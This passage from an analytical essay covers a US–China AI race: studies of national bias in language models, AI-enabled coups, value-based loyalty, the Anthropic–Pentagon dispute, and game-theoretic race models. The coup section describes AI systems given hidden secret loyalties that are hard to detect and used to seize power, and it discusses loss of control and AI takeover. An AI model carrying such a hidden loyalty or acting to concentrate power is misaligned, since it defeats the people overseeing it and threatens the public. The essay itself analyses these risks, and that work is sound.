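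These results are more compatible than their titles suggest, because models from the two countries can share most of their everyday ethics and still differ sharply about who may criticise the Chinese government. Unlike a Swiss question about the minimum wage, a question about a jailed dissident concerns something the Communist Party protects.

The newest large comparison, *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, November 2026), suggests that the language of a question affects a model's political position more than the model's maker does. The researchers had 11 models from five countries write about 14 political topics in 16 languages. For each topic and language, each model wrote ten passages in favour, ten against and ten meant to be neutral, and the researchers measured where the neutral ones fell between the two sides. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation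 and the choice of model for 12%, but systematic variation was only 12% of the total. Most of the rest came from the wording of the request. The method shows that a model's middle position moves, but not whether it moves toward or away from democracy.

Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, measured whether language models favor democratic or authoritarian leaders. They asked eight models 39 approval questions about the leaders of nearly 200 countries, scored from −1 to 1. China's DeepSeek V3 rated democratic leaders 0.18 higher than authoritarian ones on average in English, but only 0.05 higher in Mandarin. The gap for the American Llama 4 Maverick also fell, from 0.15 in English to 0.07 in Mandarin.

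State control of the media is one likely reason. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports that text scripted or curated by the Chinese state appears in AI training data. When the researchers trained an open-weight model further on such text, it became more positive about Chinese leaders and institutions. Commercial models also gave more positive answers about these subjects in Chinese than in English. So an American victory wouldn't by itself keep the Chinese state's influence out of American AI.

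Developers can also change which side a model favours, on purpose or without noticing. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared seven small models before and after the final stages of training, in which developers shape how a model responds to people. The models judged disputes between countries, such as whether one was right to shoot down another's aircraft. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was almost neutral about China before those stages and favoured it at odds of roughly 18 to 1 afterwards. Six of the seven models moved towards their maker's side, though chance would produce a split at least that lopsided about one time in eight. Qwen was the only model that clearly favoured China afterwards.

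Western models can also show geopolitical bias. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models score identical policies that were randomly described as backed by the United States, the European Union, China or Russia. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini gave substantially lower scores when the backer was China or Russia. DeepSeek mostly didn't, unless the experiment also asked for a short justification.

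All this is weak evidence about a future led by either country. A model's opinions are partly a by-product of its training text, and a superintelligence that obeyed its owner would pursue the owner's goals regardless of the opinions it expressed on topics such as divorce. The similarity between Chinese and American models is therefore only mildly reassuring. If the final stages of training can move a model from neutral to strongly partisan, a government that controlled the strongest model could make it serve any values the government chose.

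### How a race could concentrate power at home

The calculation at the start gave a state's own success a value of 1, as if everyone in the winning country would share in it. In practice, some person or group would control the system, and a race affects which one.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, a report from the research group Forethought, study how a few people, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. They think the likeliest culprits are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. With AI that outperformed the best people at weapons development, strategy and cyberattack, these leaders would no longer depend on soldiers and civil servants who might refuse orders. The report describes several dangers:

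- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
- Someone inside a project could give a system a secret loyalty that is hard to detect, and the system could keep it while working for the army or the government.
- A few people could keep the most powerful system for themselves and use it to plan and prepare a takeover.

In Wiblin's interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow …* (2025), Davidson distinguishes a military coup from two other routes to seizing power. A private group could build its own armed force of machines, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances. The last route may be the hardest to stop, because each step can look like an ordinary use of the leader's powers.

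Racing makes all of these easier. A government that fears spies will let fewer people see its best system, so fewer people can look for a secret loyalty. A government that wants to pool chips and researchers may merge competing companies into one national project, which puts the strongest AI under a single chain of command. Officials in a hurry will treat hearings, audits and court cases as delays that help the enemy. The Manhattan Project had all three features. Harry Truman was vice president for almost three months without knowing that his government was building an atomic bomb, and most members of Congress who voted for the project's budget didn't know either.

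Almost all the remedies in the Forethought report conflict with racing. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to audit their systems for secret loyalties, enforce rules against misuse, and share their strongest systems with several parties. They want governments to increase oversight and to buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier. Sharing a system gives foreign spies more places to steal it from, and keeping several suppliers means dividing the chips among them. A state that was well ahead could accept these drawbacks, but one that was barely ahead would find it easy to put off the remedies until after it had won, when the people in charge would have less reason to accept limits.

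A single project would have some advantages. It would end the race between domestic companies, and a public agency at least answers to elected officials, while a company with superintelligence might answer to nobody. The danger comes mainly from running a single project in secret. Congress could give several committees, the courts and an independent inspector access to a national project without publishing how the system works, although each person given access would make a leak somewhat more likely.

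### Whether the winner would still be a democracy

The United States remained a democracy throughout its last great technological contest, including its four years as the only nuclear power. It held a presidential election during the Second World War. It also cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, partly because soldiers wanted to go home. In January 1946, thousands of them protested in Manila and elsewhere because the army was taking too long to send them back. An army of machines wouldn't press to be sent home. An AI could also run a police force or a tax office, which an atomic bomb can't do.

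Even a modest risk of a coup changes the original calculation. Suppose that a state that wins by racing faces a 10% chance that a small group seizes control, that this would be as bad as the rival's success, and that holding back avoids the danger. The enmity needed to justify racing then rises from 0.67 to 0.87. If the chance of a coup is above about 14%, racing is the worse choice even for a state with an enmity of 1. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, and holding back would surely leave some risk of a coup. But they illustrate why people who fear tyranny most have the strongest reason to consider the risk of a coup at home as well as the risk of a rival's victory.

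Mateusz raises the subtler possibility that power changes the values of the people who hold it, even if nobody stages a coup. A small group of officials and developers who had just won control of the world's future might sincerely believe in democracy and still decide that a vote was too risky this year. They could decide the same thing the next year, and no outside power would be left to object.

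In China, one party already controls the army, the courts and the press, so a race would remove fewer checks there than in the United States. A race could therefore narrow the difference between the two possible winners, mostly by making the American one worse. The prospect of elections and free speech in an American-led future is a large part of the case for a high *e*, so an American government that suspended them to win would weaken its own reason for racing.

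Safeguards at home could also make the race less dangerous. Chinese officials have little reason to trust an American president who would personally command a superintelligence. They might be somewhat less afraid if Congress and the courts could stop the president from using it, and in the race models a less fearful rival takes fewer risks.

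## Loyalty to a country or to a view of the future

In the race models, each country is one team with one level of enmity. But people within a country disagree about advanced AI, and some care more about whether anyone should build superintelligence than about which country does. Value-based loyalty means taking sides based on the future one wants for humanity and AI rather than on citizenship. If it became common, governments would find it harder to rally people behind a race, but a different conflict might start.

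Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who led a group in Utah that tried to build artificial brains, predicted that conflict in *The Artilect War* (2001). He used "artilect" to mean a machine trillions of trillions of times more capable than a human brain. He expected the question of whether to build artilects to dominate this century's politics, as the question of who should own capital had dominated the last century's. "Cosmists" would want to build them as the next step in evolution, even if the machines might then exterminate humanity. "Terrans" would want to prevent anyone from building them, because never building them is the only sure way to avoid that risk. "Cyborgs" would want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains, but he thought Terrans would hate them as much as they hated the machines.

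He also predicted that a war between Cosmists and Terrans would kill billions of people. He got this figure by extending a graph of deaths in major wars since Napoleon. This is a poor method, because the graph has very few points and no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. His comparison with capitalism and communism also weakens his argument. People in every country took sides in that dispute, but states did most of the fighting, and Soviet and Chinese troops fought each other on their border in 1969 despite their shared ideology.

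### Why a state might build what its citizens fear

In a 2008 paper, also called *The Artilect War*, de Garis argued that rivalry between countries would help the Cosmists. He expected China to overtake the United States as the dominant power, and Americans to grow more hostile to the Chinese government. Neither country's defence ministry could then let the other get ahead in intelligent robot soldiers, so Cosmism would become "an entrenched philosophy" in both. He called this "military momentum" and thought it would be even stronger than the economic momentum of a huge robot industry.

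A ministry that wants better robots doesn't have to believe in building gods. It only has to fear losing, and so do the voters who support it. The table shows how four people might rate three outcomes. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Nobody builds superintelligence | Own country builds it | Rival builds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terran without national loyalty | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Terran with national loyalty | 3 | 1 | 0 |
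| Cosmist without national loyalty | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Cosmist with national loyalty | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Suppose a country that decides to build superintelligence gets it first, and if it holds back, its rival builds it anyway with probability *q*. For a Terran with national loyalty, building is worth 1 and holding back is worth 3(1 − *q*). This person would rather nobody built superintelligence, but if *q* is above two thirds, will support building it out of fear of the rival. A Terran without national loyalty never supports building it. A Cosmist without national loyalty wants it built but doesn't care who builds it, and so has no reason to hurry to beat the rival.

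Military momentum therefore depends more on national loyalty than on Cosmism, and also on what people believe about the other country. An American Terran who put *q* at 50% would get 1.5 from holding back and 1 from building. So far there is no good evidence that the Chinese government is racing toward superintelligence.

People who don't care which country wins may still be careless. A team with no enmity takes full precautions in the 2013 race model, but only because the model assumes disaster is the worst outcome for everyone. The Cosmists de Garis describes would risk human extinction to create artilects, so they might be reckless even without a rival.

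### How de Garis expected countries to behave

The 2001 manuscript has much more about countries than the later paper. In it, de Garis already expected a growing rivalry between the United States and China to make research on artificial brains very hard to stop. He thought governments would pay for military systems first and the technology would then spread to companies. Mostly the reverse has happened, and companies now build the most capable AI and sell it to armed forces.

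He expected a disaster to break the momentum, such as a household robot poisoning its owners or smart weapons escaping control. The public would demand a limit on machine intelligence, and the United Nations would probably try to impose one. Some countries whose economies depended on smart machines would refuse because a ban would hurt them. He gave the example of Japan, which would lose sales if it obeyed a ban that Korea or China ignored. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, but here countries would defy the ban to protect their trade rather than their security.

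Countries that adopted the ban would have to spy on their own researchers. Committed Cosmists would go underground or move to countries without a ban, and Terran countries might respond with economic embargoes. So the quarrel over artilects would partly become one between states, though they would take sides according to their policy on the machines. He thought further accidents would probably turn every country Terran eventually, and the remaining Cosmists would try to continue in secret, perhaps in space.

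This is hard to reconcile with military momentum. If neither country's defence ministry can stop while its rival continues, frightened voters in both countries may not be enough to stop them. The 2008 paper avoids this problem by supposing that a global government will probably exist by the middle of the century. Without one, or some agreement between the two countries, both could still build superintelligence despite having Terran majorities, because each majority feared the other country.

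De Garis's career is a small piece of evidence for value-based loyalty. Australia conscripted him for the Vietnam War, and he was furious that a government would make him risk his life for its ideology. He avoided serving with a psychiatrist's help and left the country. He later spent eight years in Japan, which he disliked, because the Japanese were paying for a computer he wanted to build. By 2008 he was directing a project to build an artificial brain at Xiamen University in China, with 3 million yuan over four years, while describing China in print as "a brutal one party dictatorship". He also admitted that he was torn about the machines and was a Cosmist in private but a Terran in public.

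### The audience votes

At the end of his talks, de Garis usually asked the audience to vote on whether humanity should build artilects, even though advanced ones might choose to exterminate it. The split was usually no wider than 60/40 in either direction. This surprised him, because he had first expected only about 10% to vote for building them.

The votes are weak evidence of public opinion. People who attend a talk about godlike machines are probably more interested in them than most, and they had just listened for about an hour to de Garis, who found the prospect both magnificent and terrifying. He gave no count of the audiences or voters. The votes also had no consequences, and de Garis himself expected most people to side with the Terrans once the danger felt real.

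The question also didn't mention countries. A Terran with national loyalty would vote no, but might vote yes if China were about to build an artilect. To find out how far rivalry changes people's minds, a pollster would have to ask similar groups the question with and without a rival country and compare the answers.

### Sorting people by the future they want

Daniel Faggella, who founded the AI research company Emerj, thinks two or three camps are too few. The podcast London Futurists describes his "Intelligence Trajectory Political Matrix", a three-by-three grid. One axis sorts people by the future they want, from keeping humanity much as it is to creating minds that surpass it. The other sorts them by how they would pursue that future, from strict central control to leaving developers free.

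The matrix separates people whom de Garis would put together. Two Cosmists might both want AI to succeed humanity, but one might want a single international project and the other might want no control at all. The second may find Terran libertarians better allies than the first in a fight over regulation. But the matrix doesn't include nationality. An American and a Chinese official could want the same future by the same methods, and so belong in the same square, and still be rivals because each wants their own country to be in charge.

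Faggella also predicts a "Political Singularity", when the public realises that whether to create godlike AI, and on what conditions, has become the most important political question. Other writers expect a similar change. In *A New Political Compass*, the political scientist Dan Zimmer argues that the division between left and right makes little sense when the future of all earthly life is at stake. In *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, Alexander Thomas describes an "up wing" that dreams of overcoming every natural limit and has growing connections to people in power.

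But up-wing politics can be thoroughly national. Zimmer quotes President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, who described the administration's task as "the renewal of our nation" and looked to technology to achieve it. A politician like this doesn't have to choose between loyalty to a country and loyalty to a vision of the future, because the country is supposed to bring that future about.

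In *The International Governance of AI*, Faggella assumes that people and states will always act in their own interest. He therefore expects an arms race, mostly between the United States and China, unless the world deliberately prevents one. He describes the choice as "We unite or we fight", and wants a global body to keep an up-to-date map of possible futures, steer toward the better ones, and watch for stockpiling, aggression and reckless development. Countries would first agree on distant goals and then work backwards to the policies needed now.

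Faggella doubts that any of this is achievable. He thinks agreement on which future to prefer is "probably impossible", and that uniting the world might take a war nobody would survive. His best answer is to accept that states are selfish and look for an arrangement that benefits them anyway. This seems right, and it makes the search for shared goals less important than he suggests. In the trust game, two states with completely different values can both hold back if each thinks a rushed system would hurt it and expects the other to hold back too.

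In a later interview series, Faggella looks for ways the two countries could cooperate on AGI without an arms race. The first guest was Jack Shanahan, a general who had run the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. His episode, The Trajectory's *Jack Shanahan*, still had national strength as one of its aims, with the subtitle "Avoiding an AI Race While Keeping America Strong".

### Agreement across borders

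Some evidence suggests that people take sides across borders. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on risks from AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signers want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. More than 100,000 people have signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The American signers include Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser.

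The signatories agree on little else and probably don't want the same future. They can sign together because the statement is about timing. A Terran can sign it hoping that the conditions will never be met, and a patient Cosmist expecting that they will. De Garis and Faggella both expected people to divide over their ultimate goals, but people with different goals can join this coalition because it leaves those goals open.

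Chinese and Western scientists have also issued joint warnings through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in Britain in October 2023. In Beijing the following March, Yao, Zhang, Hinton, Bengio and others proposed red lines for AI. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. They compared the task to the cooperation between scientists and governments that helped prevent nuclear war.

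These statements show that people who understand the technology can agree on its dangers whatever their nationality. They are much weaker evidence of where the signers' loyalty lies, because signing rarely forces anyone to act against their own government. Chinese signers would be unlikely to take part if Beijing objected, and the Chinese government has called for international cooperation on AI safety. The heads of the leading American AI companies did not sign the 2025 statement.

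Public opinion on AI differs a good deal between countries. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Many Americans still agreed with the Chinese majority, and if the two samples were the same size, nationality would account for only about a fifth of the variation in the answers. Ipsos surveyed people online, and its Chinese respondents were more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. The question was also only about products, and people who like current AI products can still fear superintelligence.

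The Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025, not including China. In the median country, 34% of people were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and 16% were more excited than concerned. Concern ranged from 16% in South Korea to 50% in the United States. When Pew asked whom people trusted to regulate AI well, the median was 55% for their own country, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Many people who worry about AI would therefore still rather have their own government in charge of it, which is roughly the position of the Terran with national loyalty. Neither Ipsos nor Pew asked whether people would want superintelligence if a rival were about to build it.

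### Pressure to side with one's country

Employees have sometimes put their own values ahead of their government's plans. In 2018 thousands of Google workers protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google did not renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. In February 2025 it dropped the promise, and two senior executives wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". A few months later the US Army commissioned executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir as officers in its reserve.

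Citing China helps American companies lobby only because officials and voters respond to it. This lobbying is therefore fair evidence that national loyalty is strong in Washington, whatever the executives privately believe. Transformer reports that talk of a race with China also appears to be crowding out useful policy and undermining international cooperation.

Governments also limit who may work on the technology. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, which investigated researchers with links to China. It ended after failed prosecutions and complaints of ethnic bias. In 2020 the United States barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to China's military. China's reported travel warning to its AI leaders is a milder measure of the same kind.

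The American industry can't easily become purely national, however. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, people with first degrees from Chinese universities made up 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions, and people with American first degrees 37%. One Chinese researcher, Yao Shunyu, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025. Yao wrote that Anthropic's statements about China, which it had called an adversarial nation, were about 40% of the reason. Yao was objecting to the division of AI research into national sides rather than choosing China's side, since Google DeepMind is also part of an American company.

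### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The clearest recent conflict between a government and an AI company's values is over military uses of Anthropic's Claude models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from a court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Defense Department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic three days to accept similar wording. Anthropic refused on February 26.

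On March 3 Hegseth formally decided that using Claude in the Defense Department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Such labels usually go to US adversaries such as China, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The article also reports that OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's demands.

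Hegseth had used two laws against the company, and the courts have so far split over them. In March, a judge temporarily blocked the government's action, calling it "contrary to law and arbitrary and capricious", Semafor reported. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to pause the label while it considered the case. MeriTalk reports that the judges weighed financial harm to one company against the military's need for AI during an active conflict, and sided with the government. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche welcomed the decision, saying that military authority belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

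In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Lin struck down one of the two designations, along with Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order forbidding military contractors to do any business with the company. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Lin found it telling that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with a company it called a saboteur.

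On September 25 the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation. Anthropic then asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. Morse (2026), writing on November 20 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

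For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of defence work, but it can't cut Anthropic off from its contractors' other business. Anthropic says the March designation has cost it billions of dollars, Reuters reports. Refusing the government's terms was very expensive, and it didn't keep AI out of the uses Anthropic objected to, because two competitors were willing to accept those terms. But Anthropic was able to sue its own government and partly win, which is hard to imagine in China.

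Both sides in this dispute claimed to be defending the United States and disagreed about what that required, so it would be wrong to describe it as a fight between a nation and a company loyal to humanity. Anthropic's limit on surveillance protected only Americans. Its objection to autonomous weapons was partly that AI isn't yet reliable enough for them, and it has lobbied to keep advanced chips out of China. After the August ruling, a spokesperson told Axios that the company wanted to use AI for national security "so all Americans benefit". Many disputes over AI that seem to involve value-based loyalty may turn out to be arguments within one country about its own values.

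### Three physicists and the bomb

The physicists who built the atomic bomb faced a sharper version of the conflict, and three of them resolved it in different ways.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, joined the project because he feared a German bomb. He later recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Some historians doubt parts of this account. When Rotblat learned late that year that Germany had given up on building a bomb, he asked to leave, and left Los Alamos on Christmas Eve. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why. Security officers suspected him of being a Soviet spy. Most of his colleagues stayed, and his departure made no visible difference to the project. After the war he helped start the Pugwash conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists discussed arms control, and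 he shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the organisation in 1995.

Niels Bohr, who had escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943, helped at Los Alamos and tried to change policy from the inside. He wanted Britain and the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before they used it, because he hoped this would lead to an agreement on international control and prevent an arms race. He met Churchill in May 1944 but failed to persuade him. Roosevelt seemed more sympathetic that August, but in September the two leaders agreed to keep the bomb secret and to make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. Bohr respected their decision during the war and argued publicly for openness afterwards.

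Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had found refuge in Britain and become a British citizen, gave the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. He confessed in 1950 and spent nine years in prison. Historians commonly estimate that spies saved the Soviet Union a year or two in building its own bomb. Fuchs believed in the Soviet Union at the time, so he wasn't impartial between countries. Theodore Hall, a young American at Los Alamos who passed on secrets separately, came closer to being impartial. Hall said later that he had feared what the United States might do with a monopoly on the bomb.

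Fuchs had by far the largest effect of the three, and he is the hardest to defend. He helped Stalin, and he decided alone, in secret, for hundreds of millions of people who could not object. Neither he nor Hall could have known that an American monopoly would have been worse, though someone may argue that it would have been. For decades afterward, a few bad decisions by the two superpowers could have led to nuclear war.

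An AI researcher has all these options and can do more with the last one, because a stolen model is ready to run on anyone's chips, whereas the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and factories after it got a stolen bomb design. A leak meant to prevent domination might also turn a comfortable lead into a close race, and in the race models developers often take the greatest risks when the race is close. Leaving a company is safer but does little by itself when others will take the job. Bohr's approach failed in his case and still needs a leader who will listen, but it looks the most promising for AI because scientists from the two countries already meet and know roughly what the other side can do.

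### What people owe their own country and everyone else

Many philosophers think it is right to give one's compatriots some priority. Citizens pay taxes together, obey the same laws and depend on one another in ways that create special duties, somewhat as family members do. In a more modest defence, Robert Goodin argued in 1988 that everyone matters equally, but that people are better protected if each state looks after its own citizens, just as patients do better if each doctor is responsible for particular patients. On this view, a US president should put American interests first because that is the president's job. The argument is weaker for people whose own state cannot or will not protect them, such as Chinese dissidents.

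Cosmopolitans reply that birthplace is luck. A child born in Ohio did nothing to earn an American passport, and it seems arbitrary that this should make one child's life count for more than another's. Moderate cosmopolitans accept some special duties but limit them. A father may spend more on his daughter's education than on a stranger's, but he may not harm the stranger to get his daughter a place at university. Thomas Pogge, for example, argues that our duties not to harm people are as strong toward foreigners as toward compatriots, even if our duties to help them are weaker.

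Someone who believes in national priority can defend export controls quite easily, because they mostly withhold a benefit. Racing to build a system that might kill everyone is harder to defend, since it imposes a risk of harm that would fall mostly on foreigners.

If racing added one percentage point to the chance that AI kills everyone, the expected toll among the 8.2 billion people alive would be 82 million deaths, about 3.4 million of them in the United States. If an official counted each American as equal to ten foreigners, foreigners would still make up about 70% of the weighted loss. Each American would have to count as much as about 23 foreigners for American deaths to make up half of it. An official who cared only about Americans would still have to justify 3.4 million expected deaths, roughly eight times the number of Americans who died serving in the Second World War.

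Putting one's own country first is therefore a weak reason to risk extinction. It can justify racing only if losing would be extremely bad for Americans, or if the rival would impose much the same danger anyway. A cosmopolitan could support racing on similar grounds, after counting the effects on everyone. If a Chinese victory meant permanent tyranny for the whole world, a cosmopolitan might want the United States to win even more than an American nationalist would. The two views disagree more about who must benefit to justify the risk than about whether to race.

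Neither settles whether one country may take the risk without asking the others. People often impose small risks on strangers, by driving or by flying aircraft over their houses. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests that this is acceptable when the risk is part of a fair system that also benefits the people exposed to it. A farmer who lives under a flight path, for example, can also travel by plane. Foreigners have no similar assurance about superintelligence, since the winning country may not share it and they can't vote its government out. Goodin also noticed that states may do some things to their citizens, such as conscripting them, that they may not do to foreigners. A democracy can perhaps ask its own voters to accept a danger, but their consent doesn't cover people in Nigeria or Brazil.

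A Cosmist would answer that delay harms people too. About 60 million people die each year, many from diseases that advanced AI might help cure, and nobody asks those patients whether they agree to wait. This is a serious objection to a long pause, especially if the extra time makes AI no safer. But a failed system would kill those patients too, along with their children. A government that waits too long can change its mind, which it could not do after an extinction.

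The Statement on Superintelligence calls for public buy-in but doesn't specify which public. If Americans alone decided, 4% of the world's people would accept the risk for everyone. If every country had to agree, a single government could block a technology that the rest of the world wanted. A rule between those extremes, such as consent from most large countries, would still expose some people to a danger they had rejected, though far fewer than if two governments or five companies decided by themselves.

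## When holding back serves a state's own interest

Holding back in an AI race may serve a government's own interest if racing endangers its survival and its rival holds back too. Critics of a pause usually argue that no state would keep to one, because each would gain by racing while the other waited. Researchers have used several recent models to work out when that is true.

### A race that defeats its own purpose

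*The Manhattan Trap* starts from two premises that supporters of a race usually accept. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive strategic advantage. This would require AI to improve very suddenly, since rivals could otherwise keep up or intervene, and to defeat nuclear deterrence. The other is that governments are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts both premises should expect a race to be disastrous, though they don't defend either premise.

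A rival that understood the stakes would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack it. The racing state could avoid an attack if the rival didn't understand the stakes, but then it would have nobody to race. It could try to keep the project secret, but that is unlikely to work at the scale required. The rival might also hold off from attacking because it expected to win, but that implies a close race with no time to spare for safety.

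Loss of control would also be worse and more likely. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its owner's forces, and a sudden jump in capability would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people who ran it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners.

Both states would do better if neither raced, as in a prisoner's dilemma. But most of the dangers of racing apply even to a state that races alone, since it could still lose control of its system or provoke an attack. Katzke and Futerman therefore conclude that the states are in a trust game, not a prisoner's dilemma.

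They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. (Their table swaps the other two payoffs. The text implies that a state that races alone gets 2 and the one it leaves behind gets 0.) Holding back is then better if the chance that the rival will do the same is more than one in nine, which is why they think inspections could be enough even if they are far from perfect. But if superintelligence is decisive, being left behind should be much worse than a close race, and each state would need to be far more confident that the other will hold back.

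A selfish state may also have reason to race. In another of their examples, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival would go ahead, even though it would be risking human extinction. It would stop if an agreement reduced the chance of Chinese development to below 10%.

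Fearon would deny the first premise, because he thinks nuclear weapons would still protect the state that came second. But a state would then have less to gain by winning, so his objection doesn't support racing. The second premise is easier to dispute. Governments want growth, votes and influence as well as survival, and many officials don't believe in superintelligence. A leader who expects to control the system personally may also see concentrated power as a benefit. Aschenbrenner accepts something close to both premises but thinks a state with a big enough lead would have time to be careful, so he would say the race need not be so dangerous.

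### How much danger is enough

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, assigns a value of 1 to a safe win, 0 to mutual restraint and −*D* to disaster. If racing leads to disaster with probability *p*, racing alone is worth (1 − *p*) − *pD*. When *p* is above 1/(1 + *D*), this is negative, so racing alone is worse than mutual restraint and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust game. The threshold is 50% if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more.

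The rule doesn't include how bad it would be to lose, so the essay correctly concludes that fear of losing can't turn a trust game into a prisoner's dilemma. But that fear can still stop two states from trusting each other. Suppose *D* is 9, the chance of disaster is 20%, and each state has an even chance of winning if both race. If a safe defeat is worth −1, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do so. If a safe defeat is worth −5, the threshold rises to 71%.

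A reader commenting on the essay objected that leaders have personal stakes. A leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might value a safe win far more than a government would, and so tolerate a much higher risk.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) focuses on how much speed helps. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Reaching AGI first is worth *A* and reaching it second is worth *B*. If only one country accelerates, the other still comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the risk of catastrophe. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) before subtracting *c*, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma only if that gain exceeds *c*.

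Suppose that coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and the slower of two countries wins 30% of the time. If equally fast countries each win half the time, the gain from going faster is 0.2 × 8, or 1.6. If the slower country wins 45% of the time, the gain is only 0.4.

In a second version of the model, countries can respond to each other over time. AGI may arrive in any round, and until then each country earns something from ordinary AI. Each keeps to the baseline pace until the other accelerates, then accelerates for good. In one example, the gain is 1.6 and the cost is 0.5, which would make a prisoner's dilemma if the countries chose only once. Each country earns 0.3 a round if both keep to the baseline pace and 0.2 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 0.4. Restraint fails if AGI has a 50% chance of arriving each round, but holds if the chance is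 10%. Two countries might therefore cooperate if they expected AGI in ten years but race if they expected it in two.

This result holds only if mutual caution leaves states better off than mutual acceleration even before AGI arrives. That seems doubtful, because faster development usually brings useful products sooner. Development also continues at the baseline pace, so the model is more about avoiding recklessness than about stopping. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), likewise finds that adding growing catastrophic risks to a model of the race could make cooperation possible.

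### When both pause, both race, or only one does

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest. It models two states that each either pause or race. Winning without a disaster is worth 1, and losing without one is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A disaster is worth −*C* to both states. It can be worse than a total defeat, which was never true in the 2013 race model.

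The winning state's system causes a disaster 15% of the time if that state raced and is safe if it paused. When both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead in capability and σ measures uncertainty. A state that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by exp(0.15/σ), which is about 4.5 when σ is 0.1.

Take two equal states with *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 and *C* = 3. If both pause, each wins half the time and gets 0.5 on average. A state that races alone wins 82% of the time. A win is worth 0.85 − 0.15 × 3, or 0.4, and a safe defeat is worth nothing, so racing alone is worth 0.82 × 0.4, or 0.33. The other payoffs follow in the same way:

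| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.19, 0.33 |
| A races | 0.33, −0.19 | −0.03, −0.03 |

This is a trust game, and each state should pause if it thinks the other is at least 48% likely to pause. If *C* is only 1, racing alone is worth 0.57, more than the 0.5 each state gets when both pause, and the states are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

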